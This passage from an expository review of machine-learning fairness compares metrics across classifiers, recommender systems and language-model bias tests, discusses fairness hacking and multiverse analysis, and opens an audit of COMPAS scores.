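The demographic parity and equalized odds gaps both shrink from Model 3 to Model 1, but from Model 1 to Model 2 the demographic parity gap shrinks while the equalized odds gap grows. In a benchmark of models like 3 and 1, the two metrics would agree, and a researcher might then report only demographic parity. That researcher would prefer Model 2 to Model 1 without seeing that its equalized odds gap is larger. Correlations between the metrics in very unfair models are therefore a poor guide to choosing between models that already nearly meet one of the definitions.

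*Fair Enough* recommends repeating its analysis when new data become available. An author who wants to leave out a metric therefore needs to check that it agrees with the reported one on the study's own data, for models similar to those being compared. Agreement on the direction of change is enough to support a claim that a method reduces both gaps, but an author who claims that the model satisfies both definitions needs to report both values.

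A 2019 benchmark led by Sorelle Friedler found that the effects of mitigation methods depended on how researchers split the data for training and testing. In *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), Simson, Fabris and colleagues assembled FairGround, a much larger collection of 44 datasets, and combined these with different sensitive attributes to create 136 scenarios. They tested seven mitigation methods and an ordinary model five times in each scenario, training 5,440 models in all. No method was consistently the best, and many of the changes in fairness and performance were no larger than 0.01.

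They also tried to predict how much each method would reduce the equalized odds gap from characteristics of the data. For every method, it mattered how easily a model could guess the sensitive attribute from the other information. Differences in base rates mattered a lot for some methods and hardly at all for others. A good result on COMPAS is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a hospital's records, even under the same definition.

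FairGround measures both demographic parity and equalized odds, but its published analysis focuses on how rankings change between datasets rather than between definitions. The data and code are public, so researchers could repeat Chen and colleagues' comparison on 136 scenarios instead of eight tasks.

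## Experiments on recommender systems and language models

Researchers who study recommender systems or language models lack a common set of fairness definitions like the one used in experiments on classifiers. They borrow names from classification or invent new measures, so readers often cannot compare two papers on the same problem.

Classification definitions are also hard to apply to recommendations. Vassøy and Langseth (2023), in *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems*, point out that some systems predict the rating a user would give an item, so they have no confusion matrix. Others show every user a list of fixed length. If the list holds ten films and a user would enjoy only three of those on offer, even a perfect system will make seven wrong suggestions. The effects of mistakes also differ between classification and recommendation. An applicant who will default may still be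 glad to get the loan, but a viewer gains nothing from a film they dislike.

### Eight methods under two definitions

Boratto, Fenu and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems*, tried to compare methods for making recommendations fairer to users. They found 15 relevant papers but could reproduce only eight. Only two of those eight linked to complete code, and the team had to get the remaining code from the papers' researchers or a tutorial. No two of the eight studies used both the same data and the same fairness metric, so their published results were not comparable.

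Boratto and colleagues reran all eight methods on two datasets: film ratings from 6,040 MovieLens users and the listening histories of 268 Last.fm users. They split the users into two groups by gender and, separately, by age. They then applied two definitions:

- Equal quality of recommendations. For ranked lists, they measured quality with NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when items the user likes appear near the top. For predicted ratings, they used the root-mean-square error, roughly the typical size of a mistake in rating points. The metric is the difference between the two groups' quality.
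- Independence from group. The system's predicted scores should have the same distribution in both groups. The metric is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. To calculate it, one finds the share of each group's scores that fall at or below a given value, and repeats this for every value. The statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. If 60% of women's predicted ratings and 55% of men's are 3.5 or lower, for example, the difference at that point is 0.05.

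Boratto and colleagues call their quality gap "demographic parity". In classification, demographic parity does not depend on whether predictions are correct, but the quality gap depends entirely on that. Their KS statistic is much closer to the usual meaning. If a lender approved everyone above a cut-off, the KS statistic would be the largest gap in selection rates that any cut-off could produce. Readers who know the term from classification would therefore look at the quality gap column of the tables when the KS column is closer to what they want.

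The two definitions give very different results for a system that recommends the most popular films to everyone. On MovieLens with gender groups, its KS statistic was 0.007, the joint lowest of the ten ranking models, because group membership hardly affects what it recommends. But its quality gap of 0.035 was the second largest, in favour of the larger group, presumably because that group has more influence on which films are popular.

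The same conflict appears when researchers try to make a system fairer. The table shows three MovieLens results before and after mitigation. Lower values are fairer in the first two columns.

| Method and groups | KS statistic | Quality gap | Overall quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kamishima and colleagues (PMF BDist), gender | 0.056 → 0.032 | 0.029 → 0.046 | error 0.863 → 0.870 |
| Kamishima and colleagues (PMF BDist), age | 0.084 → 0.018 | 0.039 → 0.031 | error 0.863 → 0.872 |
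| Burke and colleagues (SLIM-U), age | 0.009 → 0.095 | 0.022 → 0.014 | NDCG 0.084 → 0.048 |

Kamishima and colleagues' method trains a model to predict ratings accurately while making the predictions independent of the sensitive attribute. With gender as the sensitive attribute, it reduced the KS statistic by 43% but increased the quality gap by 59%. Some conflict is expected if the groups rate films differently, because predictions with the same distribution in both groups must then be wrong for at least one group. The quality gap can still move either way, depending on which group's predictions lose more accuracy. Across the two datasets and two attributes, this version of the method improved independence in all four cases but narrowed the quality gap in only one, for age groups on MovieLens.

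Burke and colleagues' method bases each user's recommendations on similar users, drawn equally from both groups. With age groups, it cut the quality gap by about a third but made the KS statistic ten times as large. Even the smaller gap is a doubtful improvement, because average quality fell by 43% and the gap therefore grew from 26% of the average to 29%. For gender groups on Last.fm, the method reduced the size of the gap from 0.128 to 0.072 but reversed its direction, so that the system served the larger group better instead of the smaller one. However, Burke and colleagues had designed the method for a different goal, which was to recommend certain film genres equally often to each group.

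The two definitions do not always conflict. A method by Li and colleagues, which reorders finished recommendations, reduced both metrics for gender groups on both datasets and with all four models tested, with almost no loss of quality. For age groups on Last.fm, however, it widened the quality gap with all four models. Boratto and colleagues conclude that few methods reduced unfairness substantially, and that those few rarely did so under both definitions. They could not name a best method, partly because many work only with particular models. The Last.fm results should also be read with caution because they come from only 268 people.

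### Newer measures of recommender fairness

Researchers have since looked more closely at the measures themselves. In her thesis, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Rampisela (2026) studied more than 29 of them. Some measure fairness to users, while others measure whether each item, such as a film or product, gets a fair share of recommendations. In one of her examples, researchers applied two measures, both running from 0 (fairest) to 1, to the same set of systems. One gave scores between 0 and 0.04, and the other gave scores between 0.6 and 1. A reader would conclude from the first that every system was almost perfectly fair, and from the second that all were moderately to highly unfair.

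Many fairness measures cannot reach the ends of their scales. For instance, a system with three recommendation slots to share between two items cannot treat the items equally, so even the fairest possible result may not score 0. Rampisela corrected several measures by rescaling them so that the fairest achievable result scores 0 and the least fair scores 1. This makes scores easier to interpret, but measures of different things can still disagree. She also found that some pairs of measures rank systems so similarly that calculating both is redundant, while others produce conflicting rankings.

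Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *Stairway to Fairness*, tested whether systems that are fair to groups are also fair to individuals. They asked four language models to recommend films, jobs and music, once with each user's sensitive attributes in the prompt and once without, and applied the same measures between groups and between individuals. In one example, average quality was similar for a group of 11 users and a group of 901, so the Gini coefficient between the groups was only 0.037. Across all 912 individuals it was 0.446, because quality varied widely within each group. Similarly, a system could show little difference between men and women while giving many people of both sexes very poor recommendations.

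Even measures that compare the same groups can favour different systems. The table shows two of the music recommenders. Users are grouped by gender, age and continent combined, and the prompt includes these attributes.

| | GLM-4-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average quality (NDCG) | 0.463 | 0.198 |
| Standard deviation between groups | 0.130 | 0.091 |
| Gini coefficient between groups | 0.139 | 0.298 |
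| Average quality for the worst-served quarter of groups | 0.273 | 0.043 |

Of the eight combinations of model and prompt, one with Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest standard deviation and one with GLM-4-9B had the lowest Gini coefficient. Like a difference between rates, the standard deviation tends to be small when quality is low for every group. The Gini coefficient avoids this by dividing by the average. An author who chose the standard deviation would recommend the Qwen2.5-7B system, which serves the worst-off groups about six times worse than the GLM-4-9B system.

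No measure of individual fairness consistently ranked the systems in the same order as any measure of group fairness. With only eight systems, a few swaps can change how closely two rankings agree by a lot. And when fairness was measured with the Gini coefficient, the system that was fairest to groups was also fairest to individuals on every dataset. But there is still no good reason to assume that a system that is fair to groups is also fair to individuals.

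The choice of what to count also matters for items. *A Reproducibility Study of Product-side Fairness in Bundle Recommendation* (Nguyen, 2025) examined systems that recommend several products together. Across three datasets and four methods, exposure patterns differed notably between the bundles and the individual products in them. A system could therefore share recommendations evenly among bundles and still neglect some suppliers.

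These results give authors another reason to state what they mean by fairness. Deldjoo and colleagues found that most recommender papers do not do this clearly. "Fair to users" could mean equal quality between groups, equal quality between individuals, or recommendations independent of group, and evidence that a system meets one of these definitions may also be evidence that it fails another.

### Three places to look for bias in a language model

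Language models raise the further problem of where to measure bias. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes intrinsic bias, which lies in a model's internal representations, from extrinsic bias, which appears in its outputs. Outputs include both free text and decisions, so there are three main places to look:

- Inside the model. Language models represent words as lists of numbers. A test can check whether the numbers for "engineer" are closer to those for "he" than to those for "she". It can also compare the probabilities that the model assigns to "he" and "she" as the missing word in a sentence about a chef.
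- In generated text. A test gives the model the beginning of a sentence that mentions a group, then measures how hostile the continuation is. If continuations about one religion are more hostile than those about others, the test counts this as bias.
- In a downstream task. A test checks whether the model works less well for one group, or makes different decisions about people who differ only in their group.

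Researchers often call all three measures "gender bias" or "religious bias". If the measures ranked models similarly, the choice between them would not matter much.

### Weak agreement in older models

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, compared internal bias with downstream performance in 13 models, including several versions of BERT and RoBERTa. Three internal tests measured how strongly each model associated occupations with men or women. The downstream task was to fill in a missing word. Two metrics measured whether the models' answers were closer to men's answers or to women's.

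Cabello and colleagues conclude that bias and fairness are uncorrelated, but they report only the sign of each correlation. The size can be calculated from their published scores. If the direction of bias is ignored, five of the six correlations between an internal test and a performance gap lie between −0.15 and 0.19. The sixth is 0.61, but with so few models, one result of that size among six could be chance. The internal tests also give inconsistent results. Two of them are versions of the same word association test, but their correlation is −0.13.

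A thought experiment in the same paper shows how the two kinds of measure can diverge. Suppose people in the south use the word "northern" to express disapproval, while northerners never use it. A model that classifies text as positive or negative will learn a negative association with "northern". This is a bias against northerners, but removing it would make the model less accurate on text written by southerners and no more accurate on text written by northerners. The measures diverge because the internal test concerns the people a text is about, while the performance gap concerns the people who wrote it.

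Even tests that all use generated text can agree only weakly. *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?* (Zayed, Mordido and colleagues, 2024) compared three such tests, BOLD, HolisticBias and HONEST, on ten older models, such as GPT-2 and small versions of OPT and Pythia. To make the tests more comparable, the study measured bias in the same way each time, as differences between groups in the toxicity of the model's text. The correlation between tests was still only 0.3 for gender and 0.18 for religion.

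Zayed and colleagues give six reasons for low agreement between bias tests. Four concern the prompts: their grammar, their wording, the source of the text, and whether their vocabulary invites hurtful answers. The other two are how each test calculates bias and which groups it covers. For gender, BOLD uses American actors and actresses, while HolisticBias also includes non-binary and transgender people, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

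They then raised the correlations to 0.90 and 0.98 by generating 15 paraphrases of each test's prompts, trying different combinations, and keeping the ones that made the tests agree best. This is weak evidence that the tests measure the same thing. Fifteen paraphrases allow more than 32,000 combinations for each test, and with only ten models, some combinations are likely to agree by chance. Averaging over all combinations did not produce the same improvement. A more convincing check would be to fix the chosen prompts and see whether the tests still agree on new models.

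### Whether newer models have settled the disagreement

All of these models are now obsolete, and developers have since trained their models to avoid obvious stereotypes. In September 2026, Guey, Bougault and colleagues tested ten much newer models in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*. They rebuilt ten published or purpose-made tests of output bias and applied them all to gender bias about occupations. On two of the tests, most models gave neutral answers almost every time. The other eight all detected bias but ranked the models differently.

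Guey and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings show no agreement and 1 when they are identical. W was 0.07, below both the 0.12 that random rankings would average and the 0.23 threshold for statistical significance. The table shows five models' scores on four of the tests. Positive scores favour men or follow the stereotype, and negative scores favour women.

| Model | Writing descriptions of people (Marked Personas) | Working out whom a pronoun refers to (WinoBias) | Agreeing with mirrored statements (BiasLab) | Choosing between equal candidates (Hiring) |
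| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.16 | 0.11 | −0.32 | −0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.65 | 0.00 | −0.51 | refused |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.63 | 0.35 | −0.37 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.56 | 0.18 | −0.39 | −0.83 |
| Mistral Large | 0.75 | 0.83 | −0.55 | 0.00 |

Mistral Large has the highest bias score of all ten models on WinoBias but no net gender preference in hiring. GPT-5.2 does well on WinoBias but strongly favours women in hiring. An employer who used WinoBias to choose between the two would pick GPT-5.2, which has the larger bias in hiring.

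Guey and colleagues consider two explanations for the disagreement between tests. The models may be too similar for tests of only 12 to 40 items to distinguish reliably, or the tests may measure different things. To find out which, they added six weaker models to widen the differences between models. Some tests became more consistent. For example, the split-half reliability of the Marked Personas ranking rose from 0.39 to 0.71. Agreement between tests did not improve, which they take as evidence that the tests measure different things.

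That inference is weaker than it looks, because noise could still explain much of the disagreement. Even with the extra models, BiasLab's reliability was only 0.22, compared with 0.71 for Marked Personas. If the two tests measured exactly the same bias, random error alone would limit their expected correlation to about 0.40, the square root of 0.71 × 0.22. The comparison also left out the two most reliable tests, WinoBias and Hiring.

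The direction of bias is better evidence. All ten models scored above zero on Marked Personas and below zero on BiasLab, which random error would not produce. It seems more likely that models follow stereotypes when they write freely but overcorrect when a test forces them to take a position. The pattern also appeared for social class. In forced hiring choices, the models picked the working-class candidate 273 times out of 278, while their descriptions of people still leaned mildly towards the class stereotypes.

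Age was a partial exception, because the tests agreed more than chance would predict (W = 0.32). But that result rested on only seven models and lost statistical significance when Guey and colleagues excluded tests with almost no variation. The study is also limited because the team rebuilt the tests instead of running the original code and included BiasLab, which is their own, though leaving it out made little difference. With so few models, they can rule out strong agreement between the tests but not weak agreement.

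Refusals make models even harder to compare. Claude Sonnet 4 declined every gender-based hiring choice, so Guey and colleagues had to drop it from the ranking. Counting a refusal as zero bias would reward a model for not answering, though refusing to choose a candidate by name may be the right response. Guey and colleagues suggest reporting the refusal rate separately.

### From associations to decisions

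Developers of commercial models rarely let outsiders examine the internal representations, so researchers often use prompts to find out what a model associates with a group. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether such associations predict decisions. The study gave eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, Chilean surnames that were either common or typical of the country's elite. In one test, each model divided 100 points among levels of social status for each surname. In another, it scored applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid whose applications differed only in the name.

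All eight models gave elite surnames more high-status points, by margins from 6 to 62, although the smallest margin was not statistically significant. But for five models, the surname's effect on applicants' scores was demonstrably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Gemini 3.6 Flash associated elite surnames with high status most strongly but showed almost no bias in its decisions. Across models, the correlation between the strength of this association and decision bias was 0.20.

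With only eight models, a 95% confidence interval for that correlation would run from about −0.6 to 0.8, which is too wide to show whether associations predict decisions in general. The effects on decisions were also so small that there was little for the associations to predict. Individual cases are more informative than the correlation. Gemini's result shows that a model can associate a name with high status without favouring the person who has it, so a strong association is not enough to show that a model makes unfair decisions.

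### When measures do agree

Other studies find closer links, usually when they change less of the test. *MIRAGE* (2026), a benchmark of anti-Muslim bias, compares six models' direct answers with their answers after step-by-step reasoning. The rank correlation between the two was 0.61, so prompts that produced more bias in one condition tended to do so in the other. This correlation is across prompts, whereas Guey and colleagues compared models, so it does not show that the two conditions would rank models in the same order.

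*Bias after Prompting* (2025) argues that earlier studies may have missed a link between internal and downstream bias because they used different metrics for each. It uses one metric for both and finds that bias in a pre-trained model can carry over to tasks given through prompts. According to *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025), some earlier studies found weak or negligible correlations between internal and downstream bias in models fine-tuned for a task, while others found stronger ones in models adapted with prompts or used to summarize text.

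The artificial sentences in many internal tests may explain some of the disagreement. Researchers often use pairs of sentences that differ only in the word that identifies the group. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), a simple classifier that read a model's internal representations detected bias in such pairs with a perfect AUROC of 1.0. On realistic text its AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A test that works perfectly on artificial examples can therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. An author who wants to claim that a model makes fairer hiring decisions should test hiring decisions, or first show that the substitute measure predicts them for the models in question.

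## Selective reporting and the effect of analysts' choices

An author who has calculated several fairness metrics knows which one makes the model look best. If the paper reports that metric without giving a reason, readers cannot tell whether the author chose it before or after seeing the results. In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) use the title term for picking metrics or groups so that an unfair model looks fair. They modelled it on "p-hacking", trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Unlike a scientist who p-hacks, a company testing its own model usually hopes to find no significant gap between groups, while a critic may hope to find one.

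Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) point out in *D-Hacking* that even a well-meaning developer can select favorable results by keeping whichever model scored best on one sample of data.

### Searching over groups

Meding and Hagendorff define intra-metric fairness hacking as keeping one metric and searching over sensitive attributes. They simulated 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes and a model that was right 75% of the time regardless of attribute. Although the model was designed to be unbiased, chance produced large gaps between groups for some attributes and none for others. A critic could report only the attributes with large gaps, and the developer only those with none.

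This is the multiple-comparisons problem from statistics. Suppose an analyst tests 20 attributes at the 5% level, the true gap is zero for all of them, and the tests are independent. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Testing each of the 20 attributes at 0.25% brings the chance of at least one false alarm back to just under 5%.

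Meding and Hagendorff then trained a model on a US survey of medical expenditure to predict how much health care people use. The data contained 134 yes-or-no attributes, enough to produce about seven false alarms on average if no true gaps existed. The table shows their results for race.

| Metric | Gap (points) | 95% interval | Interval corrected for 134 tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal opportunity | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
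| Equal error rates | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Demographic parity | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

All three gaps are significant before the correction, because none of the intervals includes zero. Meding and Hagendorff write that the gap in error rates is still significant after it, but according to their intervals, only the demographic parity gap remains significant.

The right correction for multiple testing depends on what the analyst set out to test. Someone who planned to examine race alone has no reason to correct for tests of 133 other attributes. A company could hide a real racial gap by testing many irrelevant attributes alongside race and then correcting for all the tests.

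### Switching metrics

In inter-metric fairness hacking, the analyst keeps the same attribute and searches for a metric that gives the desired answer. On the same medical data, four of 12 metrics showed bias against white people and eight showed bias against Black people. For widowed people, the split was two to ten. These counts include every metric, however small the gap, so some of the disagreement may be noise.

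Meding and Hagendorff removed that doubt with a second simulation, in which they made their model's accuracy 70 percentage points lower in one group than in the other. Several metrics detected the bias, but demographic parity and average odds did not. Suppose half of each group has the outcome, and the model is right for 90% of one group and 20% of the other. If its mistakes in each group are split evenly between false positives and false negatives, it still selects 50% of each group, so demographic parity shows no gap. Average odds also misses the bias because the gaps in true positive and false positive rates are in opposite directions and cancel out.

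No correction for multiple tests can prevent researchers from selecting a favorable fairness metric, because the metrics give conflicting results about a real difference, not a chance one. Meding and Hagendorff cite the COMPAS dispute, in which ProPublica compared error rates and the tool's developer, Northpointe, compared reoffending rates at each score. They do not accuse either of fairness hacking, but someone who knew both results in advance could have chosen the metric that supported their preferred conclusion.

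### Reporting only the comparisons that pass

The same freedom allows an author to report only the comparisons without a significant gap. A test can easily miss a real gap if it covers too few people. The lender's Model 1 approves 50% of group A and 38% of group B. With 100 people from each group, a test at the 5% level would detect that difference only about 40% of the time. If the model had a gap of this size for each of 20 attributes, about 12 of the tests would show no significant gap, and a paper could present those 12 as evidence of fairness.

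Correcting for 20 tests would further reduce the chance of detecting each gap, to about 10%. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains how to calculate beforehand how large each group must be. The lender would need about 265 people from each group for an 80% chance of detecting Model 1's gap in a single test.

An author who wants to claim that a gap is small can also use an equivalence test, which supports the claim only if the data rule out a larger gap. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) requires the 90% interval for the gap in selection rates to lie entirely within 5 percentage points of zero. With 100 people per group and selection rates near 50%, the interval would extend about 12 points on each side of the estimate, so even a model with no gap would fail, and the author would have to collect more data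 before claiming fairness.

### Multiverse analysis

An analyst makes many other choices between the raw data and the reported number. In a multiverse analysis, the analyst lists these choices and the defensible options for each, repeats the analysis for every combination, and reports all the results. The method comes from psychology. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a well-known study that found hurricanes with feminine names caused more damage than those with masculine names. The finding did not hold when other researchers varied the analysis. A multiverse analysis can also strengthen a conclusion. Linde and colleagues tried 144 versions of the analysis in a study of trade with China and news coverage of the country. Every estimate was in the same direction as the original, though some intervals included zero.

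Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, applied the method to fairness. Their models used US census data to predict which people under 65 with low incomes had public health insurance. They always measured fairness by the equalized odds gap between racial groups, and varied nine design choices:

- whether the model used race or sex as an input;
- which racial groups to drop from the training data;
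- whether to rescale numerical data;
- how to group ages;
- how to group incomes;
- how to encode categories as numbers;
- which of four types of model to train;
- how to divide the data for training and testing;
- where to put the cut-off.

Each choice had two to five options, which produced 61,440 combinations. The gaps covered the full possible range, from 0 to 1, and correlated only weakly with predictive performance (0.15 with F1 score).

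How the data was divided had the largest effect, accounting on its own for 37.5% of the variation in the fairness metric. An analyst can divide the data purely at random or "stratify" it, which means giving the training and test sets the same mix of races, outcomes or both. The cut-off accounted for 8% of the variation, and the interaction between the two choices for another 31%. For example, a cut-off based on the most extreme 10% of scores gave the least fair models when the team stratified by outcome, but the fairest on average under every other way of dividing the data. An analyst who tested the cut-offs under only one kind of split could easily have recommended the wrong one for the others. Five repeats with different random seeds gave similar results, but Simson and colleagues do not claim that the same choices matter most in other applications.

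They then evaluated each model in 28 ways without changing the model or its predictions. The evaluations varied in whether they compared all the racial groups separately or white people with everyone else, whether they included small groups, and whether they used the full test data or a subset, such as people in Los Angeles or US citizens. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest gaps differed by at least 0.9. One model whose scores varied by a typical amount had a gap of 0.64 under the original evaluation and 0 under the most favourable one.

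The lender's Model 1 shows how merging groups can do this. It approves 240 of the 300 creditworthy people in group B, or 80%, the same as in group A. Suppose group B consists of two smaller groups, and the model approves 216 of 240 creditworthy people in one (90%) and 24 of 60 in the other (40%). The equal opportunity gap is zero if the author treats group B as a single group, but 0.50 if the author compares group A and the two smaller groups.

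The spread of 0.9 probably exaggerates how far careful analysts would disagree. Simson and colleagues included some practices that they strongly discourage, such as excluding minorities from the evaluation, because other researchers use them. Their metric also takes the largest gap between any two groups, and the smallest racial group made up only 0.01% of the data. If a group contains only one insured person, its true positive rate is either 0 or 1, so a single prediction can determine the score for the whole model. An analyst might drop such a group because its rates are unreliable or because they are embarrassing, and the score would be the same either way.

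### Chance in data splits and training

Even two analysts who make identical choices can get different results, because training a model involves chance. Black and colleagues trained four types of model on mortgage data from Boston, using a tool that reduces the gap in approval rates between men and women. They repeated this with ten random splits of the data into training and test sets.

| Model | Average gap over ten splits (points) | Gap on logistic regression's best split (points) |
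| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 |
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 |

Logistic regression was by far the least fair on average but the fairest on that one split. A developer who tried ten splits and reported only the best would make the model look fairer than it usually is, and one who tried a single split could do the same by luck.

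A fairness result can change even when the data split stays the same. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network 50 times to predict income. The average gap in true and false positive rates between men and women varied widely from run to run, while the F1 score varied far less. The main cause was the order in which the network processed the training examples. Runs with the same order but different random starting weights had fairness scores that rose and fell together during training, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.04 for runs with the same starting weights but different orders.

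Small groups were the most affected. High-income women were the rarest group in the training data, and the share whose predictions changed during training was almost twice that of any other group. Changing a few predictions in a small group can change its error rates substantially without much effect on overall performance.

Ganesh and colleagues also found a way to measure this variation from a single training run. A network is trained in many passes through the data, and its fairness score changes noticeably from one pass to the next. The scores from the last 200 passes of one run had nearly the same distribution as the final scores of 200 separate runs. A researcher can therefore estimate the spread without retraining, but could also pick an unusually fair version of the network from those 200 passes.

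In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 101 models on random resamples of the same data and calculated how often two of the models would agree about each person. On COMPAS, this "self-consistency" was below 0.7 for about half of the people, so at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority about each of them. For nearly a quarter, it was about 0.5, which made their prediction effectively a coin toss. Yet the average gaps in error rates between racial groups were fairly small, so a model can come close to equalized odds while making arbitrary decisions about many individuals.

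Cooper and colleagues then combined the models' votes and withheld a prediction whenever the models disagreed too much. On almost every benchmark, the remaining predictions were close to fair without any mitigation method. They conclude that researchers who trained only a few models have often mistaken random variation for unfairness.

That conclusion is too sweeping, at least for COMPAS. Han and colleagues' benchmark also averaged results over ten random splits of COMPAS and still found a 20-point gap in true positive rates between two racial groups. Differences in data preparation or groups probably explain part of the disagreement. Withholding predictions also changes who the metric covers. Cooper and colleagues' simpler method, when used with one type of model, would have withheld predictions for almost half the people in COMPAS, and someone would still have to decide their cases.

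### The arithmetic behind a prediction

Computers round numbers, and the amount of rounding depends on the hardware and software. Zhang and Chu tested whether these differences could change the result of a fairness audit. They varied how the computer ran the trained models but kept the models, people's records and cut-offs fixed.

Changing only the arithmetic had little effect. On one graphics card, a common setting that rounds numbers more coarsely changed 41 of a small language model's 204,204 decisions. No audit verdict changed under the tests Zhang and Chu had planned in advance. When they weighted the data to represent the surveyed population, one gap moved from 0.04999 to just above the tolerance of 0.05, but a verdict that close to the threshold means little.

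Compressing a model had larger effects. A 24-billion-parameter language model classified 20,000 people in census data as employed or not. With standard 32-bit numbers, its gaps between men and women were 0.057 for demographic parity and 0.052 for equalized odds, so it failed both tests. A version that used 8-bit numbers to save memory and time had gaps of 0.042 and 0.039 and passed both.

The 8-bit version also classed 54% of people as employed, up from 45%. When Zhang and Chu adjusted its cut-off to select the same number of people as before, the demographic parity gap rose to 0.054, which also failed. The equalized odds gap was 0.048, but its difference from the original could easily have been due to chance, so they do not conclude that the 8-bit version is fairer. At the original cut-offs, every gap whose pass-or-fail verdict changed had been so close to the threshold that sampling error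 alone could have reversed the verdict. An author should audit the version that people will use and report how uncertain the gap is.

### Fixing the metric in advance

Selective reporting is hard to detect from the published numbers alone, as *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) found for explanations of model decisions. It is easier to prevent through preregistration, in which researchers file a time-stamped plan before they run the analysis so that readers can compare the plan with the paper.

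Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, propose registering a study in two stages. Before training a model, the researcher records the question, the outcome, the planned data processing, the metrics and the models for comparison. The researcher then registers again before opening the test data. In a fairness study, the researcher could first register the primary metric, the reason for choosing it, the groups and the acceptable gap between them, and later register the final model and cut-off. Hofman and colleagues tried their template with machine learning researchers and report that several might otherwise have produced biased estimates of performance. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from interviews about an exercise rather than a comparison of registered and unregistered studies.

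Preregistration is weaker on public datasets because researchers may already know the data. Anyone who has worked with COMPAS, for example, knows roughly which metrics will show a gap and could register a convenient one. A registered metric can also be a poor choice for the decision at hand, so the author still needs to justify it. A plan can leave room for later analyses. Zhang and Chu label each analysis as planned before all runs, planned before a later stage, or added after seeing results, so readers can see that the check with equal numbers selected, though useful, was not part of the original plan.

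### Correcting for many groups

An author who needs to test many groups can use a less strict correction than Bonferroni's. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. The analyst calculates a p-value for each group and ranks the groups from smallest p-value to largest. A p-value is small when chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap. With 20 groups and a 5% limit, the analyst compares the first p-value with a threshold of 0.25%, the second with 0.5%, and so on up to 5%, then flags every group up to the last one whose p-value is within its threshold.

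With enough data, the guarantee holds for groups that don't overlap, and also for overlapping groups, such as women and Black people, if the metric counts yes-or-no results such as errors. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) explains that if no group is truly affected, every flag is false, so in that case the procedure also limits the chance of even one false alarm. Researchers still have to disclose every group they tested, because no procedure can correct for tests they don't report.

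### Publishing the full spread

Simson and colleagues recommend publishing the complete results of a multiverse analysis. They warn against using the results to pick the evaluation with the best score, which would turn the method into a tool for fairness hacking. Evaluating one finished model in 28 ways requires no retraining. Even for the design choices, a random 1% of the combinations identified the most important choices almost as well as the full set did.

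The author also decides which options to include, and could leave out those that show a large gap. Linde and colleagues therefore recommend registering the options in advance. They also advise reporting combinations that fail to run. Omitting these failures can make an unreliable method look better than it is. For example, in Simson and colleagues' FairGround benchmark, Learning Fair Representations tended to rank well but sometimes produced no usable model.

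Meding and Hagendorff have reservations about reporting every fairness metric, because metrics based on different ideas of fairness can contradict one another. They prefer authors to report only the metrics they can justify, but accept that reporting all of them can expose hidden moral assumptions. They want authors who report them all to explain why they discounted some of the results.

A multiverse shows how sensitive a conclusion is to the analyst's choices, but not which choice is right. Counting the combinations in which a model passes does not settle this, because the count depends on which options the analyst included. Model 1 has no gap under equal opportunity or equalized odds but fails demographic parity and predictive parity, so it passes two of four tests. Adding equal false positive rates as a fifth test would raise its score to three of five, even though its loan decisions would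 be the same.

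## Audits of deployed systems

Once a court, a city or an employer relies on a model, the choice of fairness definition can affect whether the model stays in use. Three cases show how: a risk score for US defendants, a welfare screening model in Amsterdam and a New York City law on hiring tools. They can't show how often the choice changes the conclusion about a system, because journalists and auditors tend to examine systems that are already controversial or whose owners are unusually open.

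### Two verdicts on the same COMPAS scores

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's journalists obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, which used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. They matched scores from 2013 and 2014 to public criminal records and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They classed medium and high scores together as "higher risk" because the user guide from Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, said that supervision agencies take more interest in those scores than in low ones.

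| | Did not reoffend: low risk | Did not reoffend: higher risk | Reoffended: low risk | Reoffended: higher risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black defendants | 990 | 805 | 532 | 1,369 |
| White defendants | 1,139 | 349 | 461 | 505 |

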